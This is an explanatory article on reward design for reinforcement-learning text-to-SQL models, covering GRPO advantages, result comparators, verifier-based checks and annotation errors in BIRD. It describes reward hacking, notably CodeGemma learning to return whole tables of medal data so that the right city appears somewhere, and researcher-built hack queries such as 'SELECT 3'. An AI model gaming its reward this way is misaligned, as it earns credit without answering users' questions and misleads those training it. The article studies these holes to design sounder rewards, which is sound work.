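# Reward design and reward hacking in reinforcement learning for text-to-SQL

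## How is a language model trained to write SQL by reward?

Text-to-SQL is the task of translating a question in ordinary language into a query in SQL, the standard language for reading relational databases. A relational database stores data in tables, and its schema lists those tables, their columns and the links between them. Many recent text-to-SQL systems learn by reinforcement learning. A language model writes queries, a program gives each one a score, called the reward, and training updates the model to make high-scoring queries more likely. Ideally, the reward would be high exactly when a query answers the question. In practice, the program checks something easier to measure, such as whether the query returns the expected number, and some wrong queries pass. Reward hacking is when a model earns reward without answering the question.

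### The task and its benchmarks

Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Reimagining Text-to-SQL*, a survey of the field, illustrate the task with a table called Orders. Without its date column, and with four made-up rows, it looks like this:

| order_id | customer_id | year | amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 2022 | 40 |
| 2 | 17 | 2023 | 25 |
| 3 | 21 | 2023 | 60 |
| 4 | 35 | 2023 | 15 |

Suppose the question is "How many customers placed an order in 2023?" A correct query is

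`SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT customer_id) FROM Orders WHERE year = 2023`

and its result is 3. The word DISTINCT makes the query count each customer once, however many orders that customer placed. Datasets supply a reference query like this one with each question, known as the gold query. To write it, a model has to pick the right table and columns (a step known as schema linking), turn "how many customers" into a count without duplicates, and turn "in 2023" into a filter. With one table the first step is trivial. In a film database, "name" could mean an actor's name or a director's.

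Most of the research uses two benchmarks. The older one is *Spider* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), for which eleven students wrote 10,181 questions and 5,693 distinct queries over 200 databases in 138 subject areas. No database appears in both the training and the test portion, so a model must handle schemas it has never seen. The students avoided vague questions and questions that need knowledge from outside the database.

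*Can LLM Already Serve as A Database Interface?* (Li, Hui and colleagues, 2023) introduced BIRD, a benchmark closer to real workplace use. It has 12,751 question-query pairs over 95 databases totalling 33.4 gigabytes, with about 549,000 rows per database compared with Spider's 2,000. The values are messy; for example, one column stores salaries as text with "US$" in front. BIRD also has an external-knowledge field, called evidence, with short notes that connect the wording of a question to the data. A note may give a formula, a piece of domain knowledge or a synonym, or explain a stored value, for instance that "center" in a basketball database means `pos = 'C'`. Human annotators scored 72.37% on the test set without these notes and 92.96% with them.

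Both human figures are execution accuracy (EX), now the usual benchmark score. The evaluator runs the generated query and the gold query on the same database and compares the results. If $V_n$ is the gold result for question $n$ and $\hat V_n$ the model's, then over $N$ questions

$$\mathrm{EX} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[V_n = \hat V_n],$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The equals sign hides a choice, because the comparator, the rule that decides whether two results count as the same, differs between implementations. EX ignores the text of the query altogether. It therefore accepts any correct rewording, and it also accepts a wrong query whose result happens to match.

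### From a score to an update

The alternative to reinforcement learning is supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce the gold query token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). Zhong, Xiong and Socher (2017) pointed out in *Seq2SQL* that two conditions in a WHERE clause can swap places without changing what the query means, yet the training loss counts the swapped version as an error. A reward based on the query's result doesn't penalize the swap, and it requires only the correct answer, not a gold query. In *Reinforcing Code Generation*, Kulkarni and Srikumar (2025) trained the 7-billion-parameter model SQLCoder using only questions and answers, and raised its share of exactly correct answers from 31.49% to 49.83%.

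The modern version is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards because an automatic check supplies the score. In each training step, the model being trained, called the policy, receives a question and a schema and writes several complete attempts at an answer, called rollouts. In many systems, a rollout includes intermediate queries that the policy runs to inspect the data before it commits to a final one. *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (Zhu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) samples 16 rollouts per question and allows up to five turns with the database in each. The training program then runs every final query, compares its result with the gold result, and assigns an execution-match reward of 1 for a match and 0 for anything else.

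What remains is to turn the rewards into a change in the model. The usual method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning. GRPO scores each rollout against the others for the same question. For a group of $G$ rollouts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of rollout $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

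Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage. The update raises the probability of tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens in rollouts with a negative one. Training usually also penalizes the model for drifting too far from the starting model.

If one query in a group of four is correct, the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. The correct query gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. *sGPO* (2026) shows that a single success in a group of G has an advantage of √(G − 1), or about 3.87 in a group of 16. (Code that divides by G − 1 inside the standard deviation gives +1.5 and −0.5 for the group of four instead.)

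If one of the three wrong queries matches by accident, the rewards become 1, 1, 0, 0, and the advantages become +1, +1, −1, −1. The update then reinforces the accidental match as strongly as the correct query, whose advantage has dropped from 1.73 to 1. If the accidental match is the only match in the group, it has an advantage of 1.73.

Dividing by the standard deviation can also make a small bonus count as much as a right answer. Suppose all four queries are wrong but one earns a bonus of 0.1. The mean is 0.025 and the standard deviation is 0.0433, so the query with the bonus has an advantage of 1.73, the same as a single right answer among four. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division, so the advantage is 0.075 for the bonus and 0.75 for the right answer.

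If all four queries earn the same reward, every advantage is zero. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, proved that with right-or-wrong rewards the GRPO update equals a contrast between the correct and incorrect rollouts, multiplied by √(k(G − k)) / G, where k of the G rollouts are correct. For a group of four, the multiplier is 0.433 with one correct query, 0.5 with two, and zero with none or four. DAPO, another variant, discards groups where the multiplier is zero.

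### An old idea revived

As early as 2017, Zhong and colleagues trained Seq2SQL by running its queries and rewarding the results. The reward was +1 for a query with the right result, −1 for a valid query with the wrong result and −2 for an invalid query. Only the WHERE clause was trained this way; the rest used supervised losses. Reinforcement learning raised execution accuracy from 57.1% to 59.4% on WikiSQL, a set of 80,654 simple single-table questions that the same paper released. *Semantic Parsing with Syntax- and Table-Aware SQL Generation* (Sun, Tang and colleagues, 2018) reused the reward on a better-designed network, where it raised accuracy only from 74.4% to 74.6%. The same paper lists SQLNet, which used no reinforcement learning, at 68.0%. These results suggest that architecture mattered much more than reward.

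Bai, Yu and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Generate Structured Queries from Natural Language with Indirect Supervision*, had a stronger reason to use rewards because they had answers but no gold queries. They also scored individual words, an early form of the finer-grained reward terms now in use. A value correctly copied from the question into the query earned +1, and a wrong or repeated one earned −1.

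The revival came with reasoning models, language models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. Dave and colleagues date reinforcement learning with execution-based rewards, as a family of its own, to 2025, and count many of the strongest leaderboard systems in it. The policies are now large pretrained models that can already write passable SQL, which probably explains much of the difference from 2018. The model that Zhu and colleagues trained reached 94.2% on an expert-corrected portion of BIRD, above the 92.96% that humans scored on BIRD's own test set. (Experts had to correct it because many of the original gold queries are wrong.)

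### Why designers add more terms

An execution-match reward is sparse, so most rollouts may earn nothing early in training. If a policy succeeds on a question with probability p, all G rollouts fail with probability (1 − p)^G. *Single-Database Rewards Are Hackable* (Rai, Singh and Aggarwal, 2026) started from a 3.35-billion-parameter model whose queries matched the gold result only 1.4% of the time on the paper's test questions. At that average rate, at least 92% of groups of six would contain no success and so provide no reward signal for the update. *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback* (2026) found that 74% of training groups produced zero advantage on a set of Python programming tasks.

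Rewards are not always sparse, though. Rai and colleagues first fine-tuned their model on 353 scripted examples, and 84–88% of rollouts matched during the reinforcement learning that followed. How much a designer needs other reward terms depends on the starting model and how hard the questions are.

The common remedy is partial credit, which rewards a query that is wrong overall but right in some measured respect. Suppose the policy answers the question about Orders with a query that is correct except for the year, 2022, and so returns 1 instead of 3.

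An execution term measures how well the two results agree, and in its strict form it gives this query zero. A syntax term measures whether the query runs without an error, so it gives this query full marks. A schema term measures the overlap between the tables and columns in the generated query and those in the gold query; *ReEx-SQL* (2025) divides the number they share by the number in the gold query, which gives 3 out of 3. A text-overlap term measures similarity of wording. The usual version, according to the overview in *Progress-SQL* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), divides the number of distinct pairs of neighbouring tokens that the two queries share by the number of distinct pairs found in either, which gives 10 out of 12 for the wrong-year query. A judge term is a score from a second language model, based on the question and the query. A judge might well detect the wrong year,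 but Rai and colleagues object that it is another model that can be gamed.

Designers add these terms because execution match gives every wrong query the same score, zero. With the added terms, a query with the right tables but the wrong year scores higher than one that does not run, so a group of wrong queries can still produce an update. Many systems also reward format, such as putting the reasoning and the final query inside the required tags.

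Kulkarni and Srikumar judged that a reward for exact answers alone would be too sparse. Their reward subtracts 100 points for a query that fails to run, gives 1 point for one that runs, adds as many as 100 points for overlap with the right answer, and adds another 1,000 for an exact match. The large bonus may not stop the model from learning to write partly right queries, because they compared only two queries per question. In a group of two, the GRPO formula gives the better query an advantage of +1 and the worse one −1, whatever the gap between their rewards. A partly right query with 101 points, paired with a wrong one with 1 point, therefore gets the same advantage as a fully correct query with 1,101 would. The bonus has an effect only when at least one query in the pair is correct.

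### Hacks, constructed hacks and luck

A false-positive reward is a full reward given to a query that is not equivalent to a correct one. Wrong queries can also receive partial reward, and in either case how the query came about matters a great deal.

A reward hack is a query or behaviour that collects reward by a route that does not answer the question. The clearest evidence for one is a pattern that grows during training. Kulkarni and Srikumar saw this in CodeGemma, the other model they trained. Asked for the city where an athlete had won the most medals, it returned everything the database held on that athlete's medals, with a query of the form

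`SELECT * FROM medal m JOIN ... WHERE a.name = 'Shevon Jemie Lai'`

The query received 101 points because its output contained the right city somewhere. It also worked for other questions with only the name changed, so training kept reinforcing it. SQLCoder was trained with the same reward but did not learn to write such queries, so the reward alone does not determine whether a model learns a hack.

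A constructed hack is one that researchers write themselves to test a reward. For the question about Orders the simplest is

`SELECT 3`

which returns the right number without reading the table. Rai and colleagues built 2,839 such queries, some with the answer typed in, some with hard-coded row identifiers and some that return an empty result. If a reward pays them, it has a hole. Whether a policy would ever find that hole is a separate question, and only training runs can answer it.

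A lucky query is an ordinary mistake whose result happens to match on the database used for grading. For the same question,

`SELECT COUNT(*) FROM Orders WHERE year = 2023`

counts orders instead of customers. It returns 3 only because nobody in the table ordered twice that year. Let customer 17 place one more order in 2023 and it returns 4, while the correct answer stays at 3. The agent that Rai and colleagues trained made this very mistake. It counted orders when asked how many distinct customers had bought a grocery product in 2025, and both counts came to 10. On a second copy of the database the right answer was 12 and the agent's query gave 15.

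Zhong and colleagues warned of such coincidences in 2017. They noted that counting names and counting social security numbers give the same total as long as no two people with different names share a number. Such matches can occur without any exploitation, so lucky queries should not all be counted as hacks. They still affect training, because the advantage formula treats a lucky match like any other, and the model can learn a mistake that matches often enough.

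## When do two query results count as the same?

A wrong query can earn full reward because its result happens to equal the gold result, or because the comparator ignores a difference between the two. A comparator can also reject a correct answer because of its layout. Published comparators differ mainly in how they treat repeated rows, the order of rows and the order of columns.

### The same results under different rules

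Take the Orders table again, with the question "Which customers have placed an order?" The gold query is

`SELECT DISTINCT customer_id FROM Orders`

and it returns 17, 21 and 35. Without DISTINCT, the query returns one row per order: 17, 17, 21 and 35.

The standard comparator for BIRD converts each result to a set of rows, which ignores order and duplicates. Suppose the gold query returns customers 17, 21 and 35 with customer 17 listed once, and a faulty query returns the same customers with 17 listed twice. Both results become {17, 21, 35}, so the faulty query earns the full reward of 1. Comparing the results as multisets would reject the faulty query, because a multiset also ignores order but counts duplicates.

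Now suppose the question is "List the customers who ordered in 2023 and the amounts, largest first." The gold query is

`SELECT customer_id, amount FROM Orders WHERE year = 2023 ORDER BY amount DESC`

Here is its result, next to the results of two variants:

| Gold query | Without ORDER BY | Columns swapped |
|---|---|---|
| 21, 60 | 17, 25 | 60, 21 |
| 17, 25 | 21, 60 | 25, 17 |
| 35, 15 | 35, 15 | 15, 35 |

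Without ORDER BY, the query typically returns rows in the order the database stores them, so the ranking is wrong. Set matching and multiset matching both reward this query because neither checks order. The query with swapped columns has every value right, and most readers would accept it, but set matching gives it zero because it treats (60, 21) and (21, 60) as different rows.

BIRD-style matching therefore pays some wrong queries and rejects some right ones. (*Fundamental Challenges in Evaluating Text2SQL Solutions and Detecting Their Limitations* (2025) describes it as ignoring column order too, but the published pseudocode compares whole rows, so a swap fails.) Two groups have built replacements and used them as rewards. Chen, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *DualSQL*, proposed Robust Execution Match (REX), and Papicchio, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Think2SQL*, proposed a refined EX.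 On the three examples, the rules work out as follows:

| Query | Set match | Multiset match | Refined EX | REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DISTINCT missing (wrong) | pays | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| ORDER BY missing (wrong) | pays | pays | pays | rejects |
| Columns swapped (correct) | rejects | rejects | pays | pays |

Set matching misses errors mostly on questions whose answer is a list. If a query leaves DISTINCT out of a count, the number usually changes, and any comparator will detect the error. Likewise, a query that should return only the top customer will usually return a different customer if it leaves out ORDER BY.

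### What an unchecked error does to training

If four rollouts answer the question about which customers have placed an order and only one uses DISTINCT, set matching gives all four full reward, so the group provides no learning signal. The update reinforces the DISTINCT query only under multiset matching, which gives the other three no reward.

Muraleedharan Nair, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Blindness*, proved a general version of this. They measure how sensitive a reward R is to an error type e by comparing the average reward of queries with and without the error:

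$$\mathrm{RES}(R,e) = \big|\,\mathbb{E}[R \mid \text{error present}] - \mathbb{E}[R \mid \text{error absent}]\,\big|.$$

If this difference is zero, queries with the error get the same average advantage as queries without it, so training does not systematically remove the error. The error can still become rarer by chance, or because it tends to occur alongside something the reward measures.

The same paper reports a simulation of GRPO with two kinds of error. Faulty joins that never changed the query result were still at their starting rate of 20% after 2,000 steps, while faulty filters, which usually changed it, fell to 0.4%. The simulated policy was a pair of error probabilities rather than a language model, so the simulation illustrates the theorem but doesn't show how large the effect is in practice.

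### Robust Execution Match

REX compares a gold result with a generated one in six steps.

1. It checks whether the gold query contains ORDER BY. If so, row order counts.
2. It pairs up columns that have the same name.
3. It lines up the rows. If order counts, the first row goes with the first, the second with the second, and so on. Otherwise, an assignment algorithm looks for the pairing of rows that agrees best.
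4. It pairs the remaining columns by content, again looking for the best agreement. If no names match and there are at most four columns, it tries every column order.
5. It scores how well the paired cells agree, then lowers the score for surplus columns and rows. With G for the gold result and S for the generated one, the adjustment is

$$\text{score} \times \frac{|G_{\text{cols}}|}{\max(|G_{\text{cols}}|,|S_{\text{cols}}|)} \times \frac{|G_{\text{rows}}|}{\max(|G_{\text{rows}}|,|S_{\text{rows}}|)}.$$

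6. It counts the results as the same only if the final score is exactly 1.

The query without DISTINCT returns four rows instead of three, so its score can be at most 0.75. The query without ORDER BY matches the gold result only in the last row and scores about a third. Neither query receives any correctness reward, because REX gives no partial credit in training.

Pairing rows is slow for large results, so when a result has more than four columns and order doesn't count, REX lines up the rows using only the one or two columns with the most distinct values. If those columns contain repeated values, REX could pair the wrong rows and reject a correct result.

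To test REX as a reward, Chen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write SQL with either EX or REX as the comparator. They then scored both versions on BIRD's development set under both measures:

| Comparator used in the reward | EX (%) | REX (%) |
|---|---|---|
| EX | 69.2 | 63.7 |
| REX | 69.6 | 66.7 |

On a set of 1,534 questions, the 3.0-point gain in REX is about 46 questions, and the 0.4-point gain in EX is about six. The EX gain is too small to count as an improvement, since the REX-trained model's EX score had a standard deviation of 0.28 points between runs. The result does suggest that training on the stricter rule does not lower scores under the benchmark's own looser rule.

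The REX gain is more convincing because Chen and colleagues found that the EX-trained model did poorly on questions that need DISTINCT or ORDER BY, which are the cases where EX can't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

The EX-trained model was probably not hacking its reward. Before training, the same base model scored 60.9 on EX and 56.6 on REX, a gap of 4.3 points, although with a different prompt. The gap was 5.5 points after training on EX and 2.9 after training on REX. The model seems to have tended to leave out these clauses from the start, and the EX reward did little to correct this.

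REX changes the treatment of duplicates, row order and column order at once, so the experiment can't show which change helped. The result also appears to rest on one training run per comparator, and Rai and colleagues found that changing the random seed could reverse which of two rewards did better. REX is also both the reward and the measure of the gain. If annotators used DISTINCT in a particular way, the model may have gained some of those 46 questions by learning their habits rather than by answering more questions correctly.

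Besides the reward, the ability to run SQL at test time affects these errors. When Chen and colleagues removed their full system's tool for doing this, EX fell by 2.5 points and REX by 6.8. A model that can see its query's results may notice that customer 17 appears twice.

### Refined EX

The comparator in *Think2SQL* is simpler. It checks that both results have the same number of rows, then sorts the cells within each row, sorts the rows, and compares the two lists. The row count and the row-by-row comparison catch a missing DISTINCT, and sorting the cells makes column order irrelevant. Sorting the rows discards their original order, so a query that is missing an ORDER BY still earns full reward.

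Sorting the cells within each row can also make a wrong result match when it wouldn't under REX. Suppose a question asks for the winner's and the loser's goals in each football match, and a query returns the home and away goals instead. For a match that the away team won 2–1, the gold row is (2, 1) and the query's row is (1, 2). After sorting, both are (1, 2). REX reorders whole columns, so it would reject this query as long as the home team won some of the other matches.

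Papicchio and colleagues scored the same models under standard and refined EX, and refined EX gave lower scores on BIRD but higher scores on Spider, the two main benchmarks. On BIRD, a model trained with the reward from an earlier system, SQL-R1, scored 62.7% under standard EX and 57.0% under refined EX, a difference they attribute mainly to DISTINCT. On Spider, a model trained mainly on execution match scored 76.9% under standard EX and 81.1% under refined EX, because standard EX had rejected harmless column swaps. Averaged over all their benchmarks, the five rewards they compared ranked the same under both measures.

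Which comparator gives the higher score can also depend on the model. On Spider, Chen and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model scored higher under REX than under EX (85.3% against 81.9%), while their 8-billion-parameter model scored lower under REX (80.8% against 83.1%). Adding a fixed amount to a score under one comparator therefore can't convert it into a score under another.

Papicchio and colleagues also used refined EX in their rewards, but they didn't train a matching model with standard EX, so their results show how much the comparator affects a score but not how much it affects what a model learns.

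### What strict matching misses

Even a strict comparator compares only the two query results, so it accepts an incorrect query that returns the right result by chance. For example, a query missing a required ORDER BY passes if the database happens to store the rows in the right order.

*ETM* (2024) gives a subtler pair of queries, `SELECT count(dog_id) FROM dogs` and `SELECT count(*) FROM dogs`. Their results differ only when some dog has no ID. If the schema forbids missing IDs, the queries are equivalent. If the schema allows them but the current data has none, the queries are not equivalent but return identical results, so no comparator can tell them apart. This limit matters in practice. In an audit by Rai and colleagues, a strict comparator still rewarded 29.5% of deliberately broken queries, compared with 37.5% for set matching.

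### When strictness rejects a right answer

A strict comparator also enforces choices the question may have left open. "Which three customers spent the most?" doesn't clearly require a ranking, but the gold query will probably use ORDER BY to find the three. REX would then reject a result that lists the right three customers in a different order. *UniQL* (2026), a benchmark covering several SQL dialects, also treats ORDER BY in the query as the sign that order matters.

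Royer, Oester and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Cross-Dialect Gap*, built DF-Match, a comparator that bases this decision on the question instead. A language model labels each question by whether it asks for a ranked result and whether it fixes the number of rows. The model labelled 13.4% of BIRD's questions as ranked. On 103 hand-labelled questions, its balanced accuracy on ranking was 93.4%. This is less risky than having a language model judge queries, because the label depends only on the question and the policy's output cannot change it.

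DF-Match also handles ties. If two clients share the highest spending and the gold query ends in `LIMIT 1`, the gold result contains whichever client the database returned first. Set matching, multiset matching and REX all reject a result with the other client, so training with them would reinforce one of two equally good answers and discourage the other. DF-Match runs an extra query that lists every client with the top amount, and accepts any of them.

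Royer and colleagues checked DF-Match on 103 cases where it disagreed with standard BIRD matching. A human annotator agreed with DF-Match in 99 of them. Only one annotator, a member of the research team, judged each case. The sample contains only disagreements, so it can't reveal errors that both comparators make.

Unlike REX and refined EX, DF-Match accepts results that differ only in how many times rows repeat, so it would reward the query without DISTINCT. This leniency would help if the gold query for "Which customers have placed an order?" had left out DISTINCT. A policy that listed each customer once would then get no reward under REX, although its answer is arguably better. But DF-Match would also reward a mistaken query when the repeats matter, for example when someone uses the list to send one letter per row.

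Researchers also disagree about extra columns. *ABISS* (2026), a benchmark for systems that interact with users, accepts them as long as they don't change the answer, because models often include an identifier or a count. REX rejects any extra column. Rejecting them is probably safer for a reward, because a policy rewarded for results with extra columns could learn to return many columns so that one of them is right.

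Designers can avoid some of these conflicts by choosing the training questions more carefully. Rai and colleagues shuffled the stored rows of each database and kept a question only if its gold query still gave the same result, which removes questions whose answer depends on how the database breaks a tie. Shuffling can't settle whether a user wanted duplicates, so someone has to reword those questions or correct their gold queries.

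## How often does execution match pay a wrong query or reject a right one?

Even with a perfect comparator, an execution-match reward can be wrong in two ways. A wrong query can return the right result by luck, and a correct query usually gets no reward when the gold query is wrong. The fullest measurements of both problems come from ReViSQL, which Zhu, Choi and colleagues trained to human-level accuracy on BIRD. They used a program to search for databases on which a rewarded query and the gold query return different results, and had SQL experts check about 2,500 of BIRD's training items.

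### An average that matched by luck

One question asks how much money Lucas Wyldbore spends on book orders on average. Without its joins, the gold query looks like this:

`SELECT AVG(total) FROM (SELECT SUM(price) AS total FROM order_lines WHERE customer = 'Lucas Wyldbore' GROUP BY order_id)`

It adds up the prices in each order and then averages the totals. The policy wrote, in effect,

`SELECT AVG(price) FROM order_lines WHERE customer = 'Lucas Wyldbore'`

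which averages the prices of individual books. The two results were the same because each of this customer's orders contained a single book, so the wrong query earned full reward.

If the two orders cost 10 and 20, both queries return 15. If the first order had also included a book for 6, the order totals would be 16 and 20, and the gold query would return 18. The policy's query would average the book prices 10, 6 and 20 and return 12. Execution match can therefore catch the mistake only on a database where some order has two books.

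### How a verifier finds such a database

The ReViSQL team used VeriEQL (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), a program that tests whether two SQL queries are equivalent. Deciding this for all possible databases is impossible in general, so VeriEQL uses bounded verification, which considers every database with at most N rows per table.

It doesn't build these databases one by one. It sets up a table with N rows whose cells are unknowns, like the x and y of an algebra problem, and lets any row be absent. It then writes down the rules of the schema, for instance that no two orders share an order_id, and translates each query into a formula for its result in terms of the unknowns. Finally, it passes everything to a solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetic conditions. With $\Phi_C$ for the schema's rules, $\Phi_1$ and $\Phi_2$ for the two queries, and $R_1$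 and $R_2$ for their results, the solver tries to satisfy

$$\Phi_C \wedge \Phi_1 \wedge \Phi_2 \wedge (R_1 \neq R_2).$$

For the question "How many customers placed an order in 2023?", the correct query uses `COUNT(DISTINCT customer_id)` and the lucky one uses `COUNT(*)`. With a bound of one row, the solver finds no counterexample, because both queries return 1 if the row is from 2023 and 0 otherwise. With a bound of two rows, it can give both rows the year 2023 and the same customer. The correct query then returns 1 and the lucky one returns 2, which proves that the queries are not equivalent.

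If the solver finds no counterexample, the queries agree on all databases up to the bound, but they may still differ on larger ones. Suppose the correct query returns customers with more than five orders, and the policy writes "more than six". If the bound allows only two rows in Orders, no customer can have more than two orders, so both queries return nothing and the mistake goes undetected.

### One reward in three

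The ReViSQL team applied this check in a 300-step pilot training run with Kimi-K2.6, a large open-weight language model. VeriEQL refuted between 28.8% and 38.4% of the queries that had earned a positive reward. The share averaged 32.8% and didn't fall as the model improved.

The share didn't climb steadily either. A policy that was learning to exploit coincidences should produce more of these queries over time. The flat share suggests that most of them matched by luck, or that the verifier refuted them for other reasons, rather than that they were reward hacks. The book query looks like an ordinary mistake.

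A refutation shows only that a query and the gold query return different results on some possible database, not which of them is wrong or whether the difference matters. Thinking Machines' *Putting Task Expertise into RL Achieves State-of-the-Art Performance on Text-to-SQL*, a blog post from the company whose training service the team used, therefore overstates the finding when it says that the reward reinforced the wrong query nearly one time in three.

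The best evidence comes from *SpotIt* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025), which extended VeriEQL to dates and text and applied it to the output of ten text-to-SQL systems on BIRD's development set. For the system with the highest execution accuracy, the check refuted 207 of the 1,094 queries that had passed execution match, or 19%. Across all ten systems, the share was between 15% and 21%.

Klopfenstein and colleagues then inspected 50 of the refuted queries from the top system. The generated query was the main problem in only 26% of them. The question was ambiguous in 10%, and the gold query was at fault in most of the rest. One gold query, meant to find patients with an abnormal protein level, contained the condition `rnp != '-' OR '+-'`. The annotator wanted to exclude both values, but SQLite treats the text after OR as false, so the condition excludes only the first. All ten systems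 wrote queries that differed from this gold query. The check refuted every system's matching query on 36 questions, and the gold query was faulty for 31 of those questions.

If the sample of 50 is representative, only about 5% of the top system's matches (26% of 19%) were wrong queries that passed by luck. Rai and colleagues found a similar rate, 5–8% of matches in training, by rerunning queries on hidden copies of the database. Their figure is probably too low, since a similar set of copies caught only 54 of 103 deliberately broken queries that had passed on the original database.

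The true rate in ReViSQL's pilot could still be well above 5%. The team worked on the reward only after cleaning its data, so the pilot probably used corrected gold queries. If so, far fewer refutations would be caused by errors in the gold query. A policy in training also explores more than a finished system does.

Several features of the verifier push the 32.8% in different directions:

- VeriEQL can time out, and it doesn't support some SQL features, such as window functions. The ReViSQL team allowed 30 seconds per check and treated an undecided query as correct, which lowers the count.
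- The bound was only two rows per table, which also lowers the count, though perhaps not by much. Klopfenstein and colleagues found many more counterexamples with two rows than with one, and few more beyond three.
- Some counterexamples are false, because the formulas only approximate what a real database does. Klopfenstein and colleagues reran theirs in SQLite, and 93–96% held up. ReViSQL's setup also reduces every column to either a whole number or text, which may add errors.
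- VeriEQL as published counts duplicate rows, whereas standard BIRD grading ignores them. If ReViSQL used it unchanged, some of the refuted queries lacked only a DISTINCT, and set matching would pay them on every database. That is a fault of the comparator, not luck.

The 32.8% is therefore best read as the share of rewarded queries that failed a strict but fallible test of equivalence to the gold query. The share that gave users a wrong answer because of faulty query logic is probably smaller, and nobody has measured it directly during training on BIRD.

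### Why training may not remove these errors

The Reward Blindness theorem of Muraleedharan Nair and colleagues may explain why such errors persist. It concerns errors for which RES is zero, meaning that queries with the error and queries without it earn the same average reward. That shared average must also be the overall average reward, $b$. Since the advantage of a query is $A = R - b$, both groups have an average advantage of zero:

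$$\mathbb{E}[A \mid e \text{ present}] = \mathbb{E}[A \mid e \text{ absent}] = 0.$$

The update therefore has no consistent tendency to make the error rarer.

Their example is the question "How many female students are enrolled?" The gold query counts rows in the students table. The policy's query also joins the enrolments and courses tables, which it doesn't need, and returns the same number. Both queries get a reward of 1 and therefore the same advantage, so the reward doesn't discourage the extra joins.

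If the extra join leaves the result unchanged on every possible database, the query is slower but still correct, and full reward is reasonable. But if the result is unchanged only because every student happens to take exactly one course, the query matches by luck, like the average over book prices.

An error that happens not to change the result on one question will usually change it on another. For example, another training question may involve a customer who bought two books in one order, where the same mistake gets zero reward. In the simulation by Muraleedharan Nair and colleagues, when 30% of join errors changed the result, training with execution match cut the join error rate from 20% to 5.4% in 500 steps. Adding a direct penalty for these errors lowered the rate to 2.1%, or to 3.3% when the error detectors were unreliable. Execution match therefore corrects partly hidden errors slowly,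 and a separate check can speed this up even if it is often mistaken.

The simulation may understate how well real training removes hidden errors. It treats each type of error as an independent random event, whereas a language model that learns to group rows by order on one question will probably do so on others.

The paper's data on real errors is also limited, because it comes from four systems that all prompted the same model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without reinforcement learning. Automatic detectors flagged unnecessary joins in 5.1–11.9% of their queries, but for one system fewer than half of the flagged queries were actually wrong. Muraleedharan Nair and colleagues also compared a weak system with a strong one to see whether errors with high RES had declined more. The rank correlation was 0.95 across four error types but fell to −0.05 when they added a fifth. The theorem is sound as a statement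 about averages, and ReViSQL's flat 32.8% is consistent with it, but no one has yet confirmed it by training a language model.

### Half of the gold queries were wrong

The second problem, a wrong gold query, was more common. For each of the 2,500 BIRD training items, a language model wrote an error report, and an expert looked for errors independently before reading it. The expert then drafted a correction, and a second expert checked the result. The experts found errors in 52.1% of the gold queries, 26.2% of the questions and 18.2% of the evidence notes that come with the questions. At least one error appeared in 61.1% of the items. The language model found only 24.5% of the errors, although 90.6% of those it reported were real.

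Many of the errors are simple mistakes. For the question of how many male users have posted a tweet with over 1,000 likes, the gold query selected tweets with more than 10 likes and counted tweets instead of users. Other errors are subtler, such as a query for the most-rated movie that returns only one title when several are tied, or a body mass index calculation that includes players whose weight is missing.

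The team's procedure sent back any correction that returned the same result as the original query, so for roughly half of the items, a policy that wrote exactly what the experts considered correct would have received no reward under the original data. The experts also reworded some questions, so this is only an estimate of how often the original reward rejects a right answer. It is still far higher than any plausible rate of wrong queries matching by chance.

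BIRD's evaluation questions have the same problem. Jin, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, found errors in 52.8% of the items in BIRD Mini-Dev, a selection of about 500 development questions, and in 62.8% of the 121 items they could check from Spider 2.0-Snow, a newer benchmark. One BIRD question asks about enrolment in grades 1 through 12, but its gold query uses a column that also includes kindergarten.

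Jin and colleagues corrected 100 development questions and rescored 16 systems on them. CHESS rose from 62% to 81%, which moved it from seventh place to first. Before correction, the rankings on these 100 questions closely matched those on the full development set (a rank correlation of 0.85), but they matched the rankings after correction much less closely (0.32). A leaderboard gain from a new reward may therefore partly reflect better agreement with the annotators' mistakes.

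### How a policy learns the annotators' mistakes

Some wrong gold queries only waste a question and don't teach the policy anything wrong. Nothing in the question about tweets would lead a policy to guess 10 instead of 1,000, so all rollouts will probably fail and every advantage will be zero.

Errors that follow a pattern are worse. In the earlier question of how many customers ordered in 2023, suppose customer 17 placed a second order that year and the annotator forgot DISTINCT. The gold result is now 4, although the right answer is 3. If three rollouts in a group of four use DISTINCT and one doesn't, the three correct queries get a reward of 0 and the wrong one gets 1. Under GRPO, the wrong query then has an advantage of +1.73 and each correct query has −0.58. When annotators forget DISTINCT in many places, the model is rewarded for making a habit of leaving it out.

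The ReViSQL team saw signs of this in a model trained on uncorrected data, which used DISTINCT properly on only 5 of the 30 test problems that needed it. Some of this habit may have come from the starting model, since Chen and colleagues found in *DualSQL* that their model did badly on such questions even before training. The ReViSQL team also found an overall drop in accuracy, described below, which is better evidence that training itself did harm.

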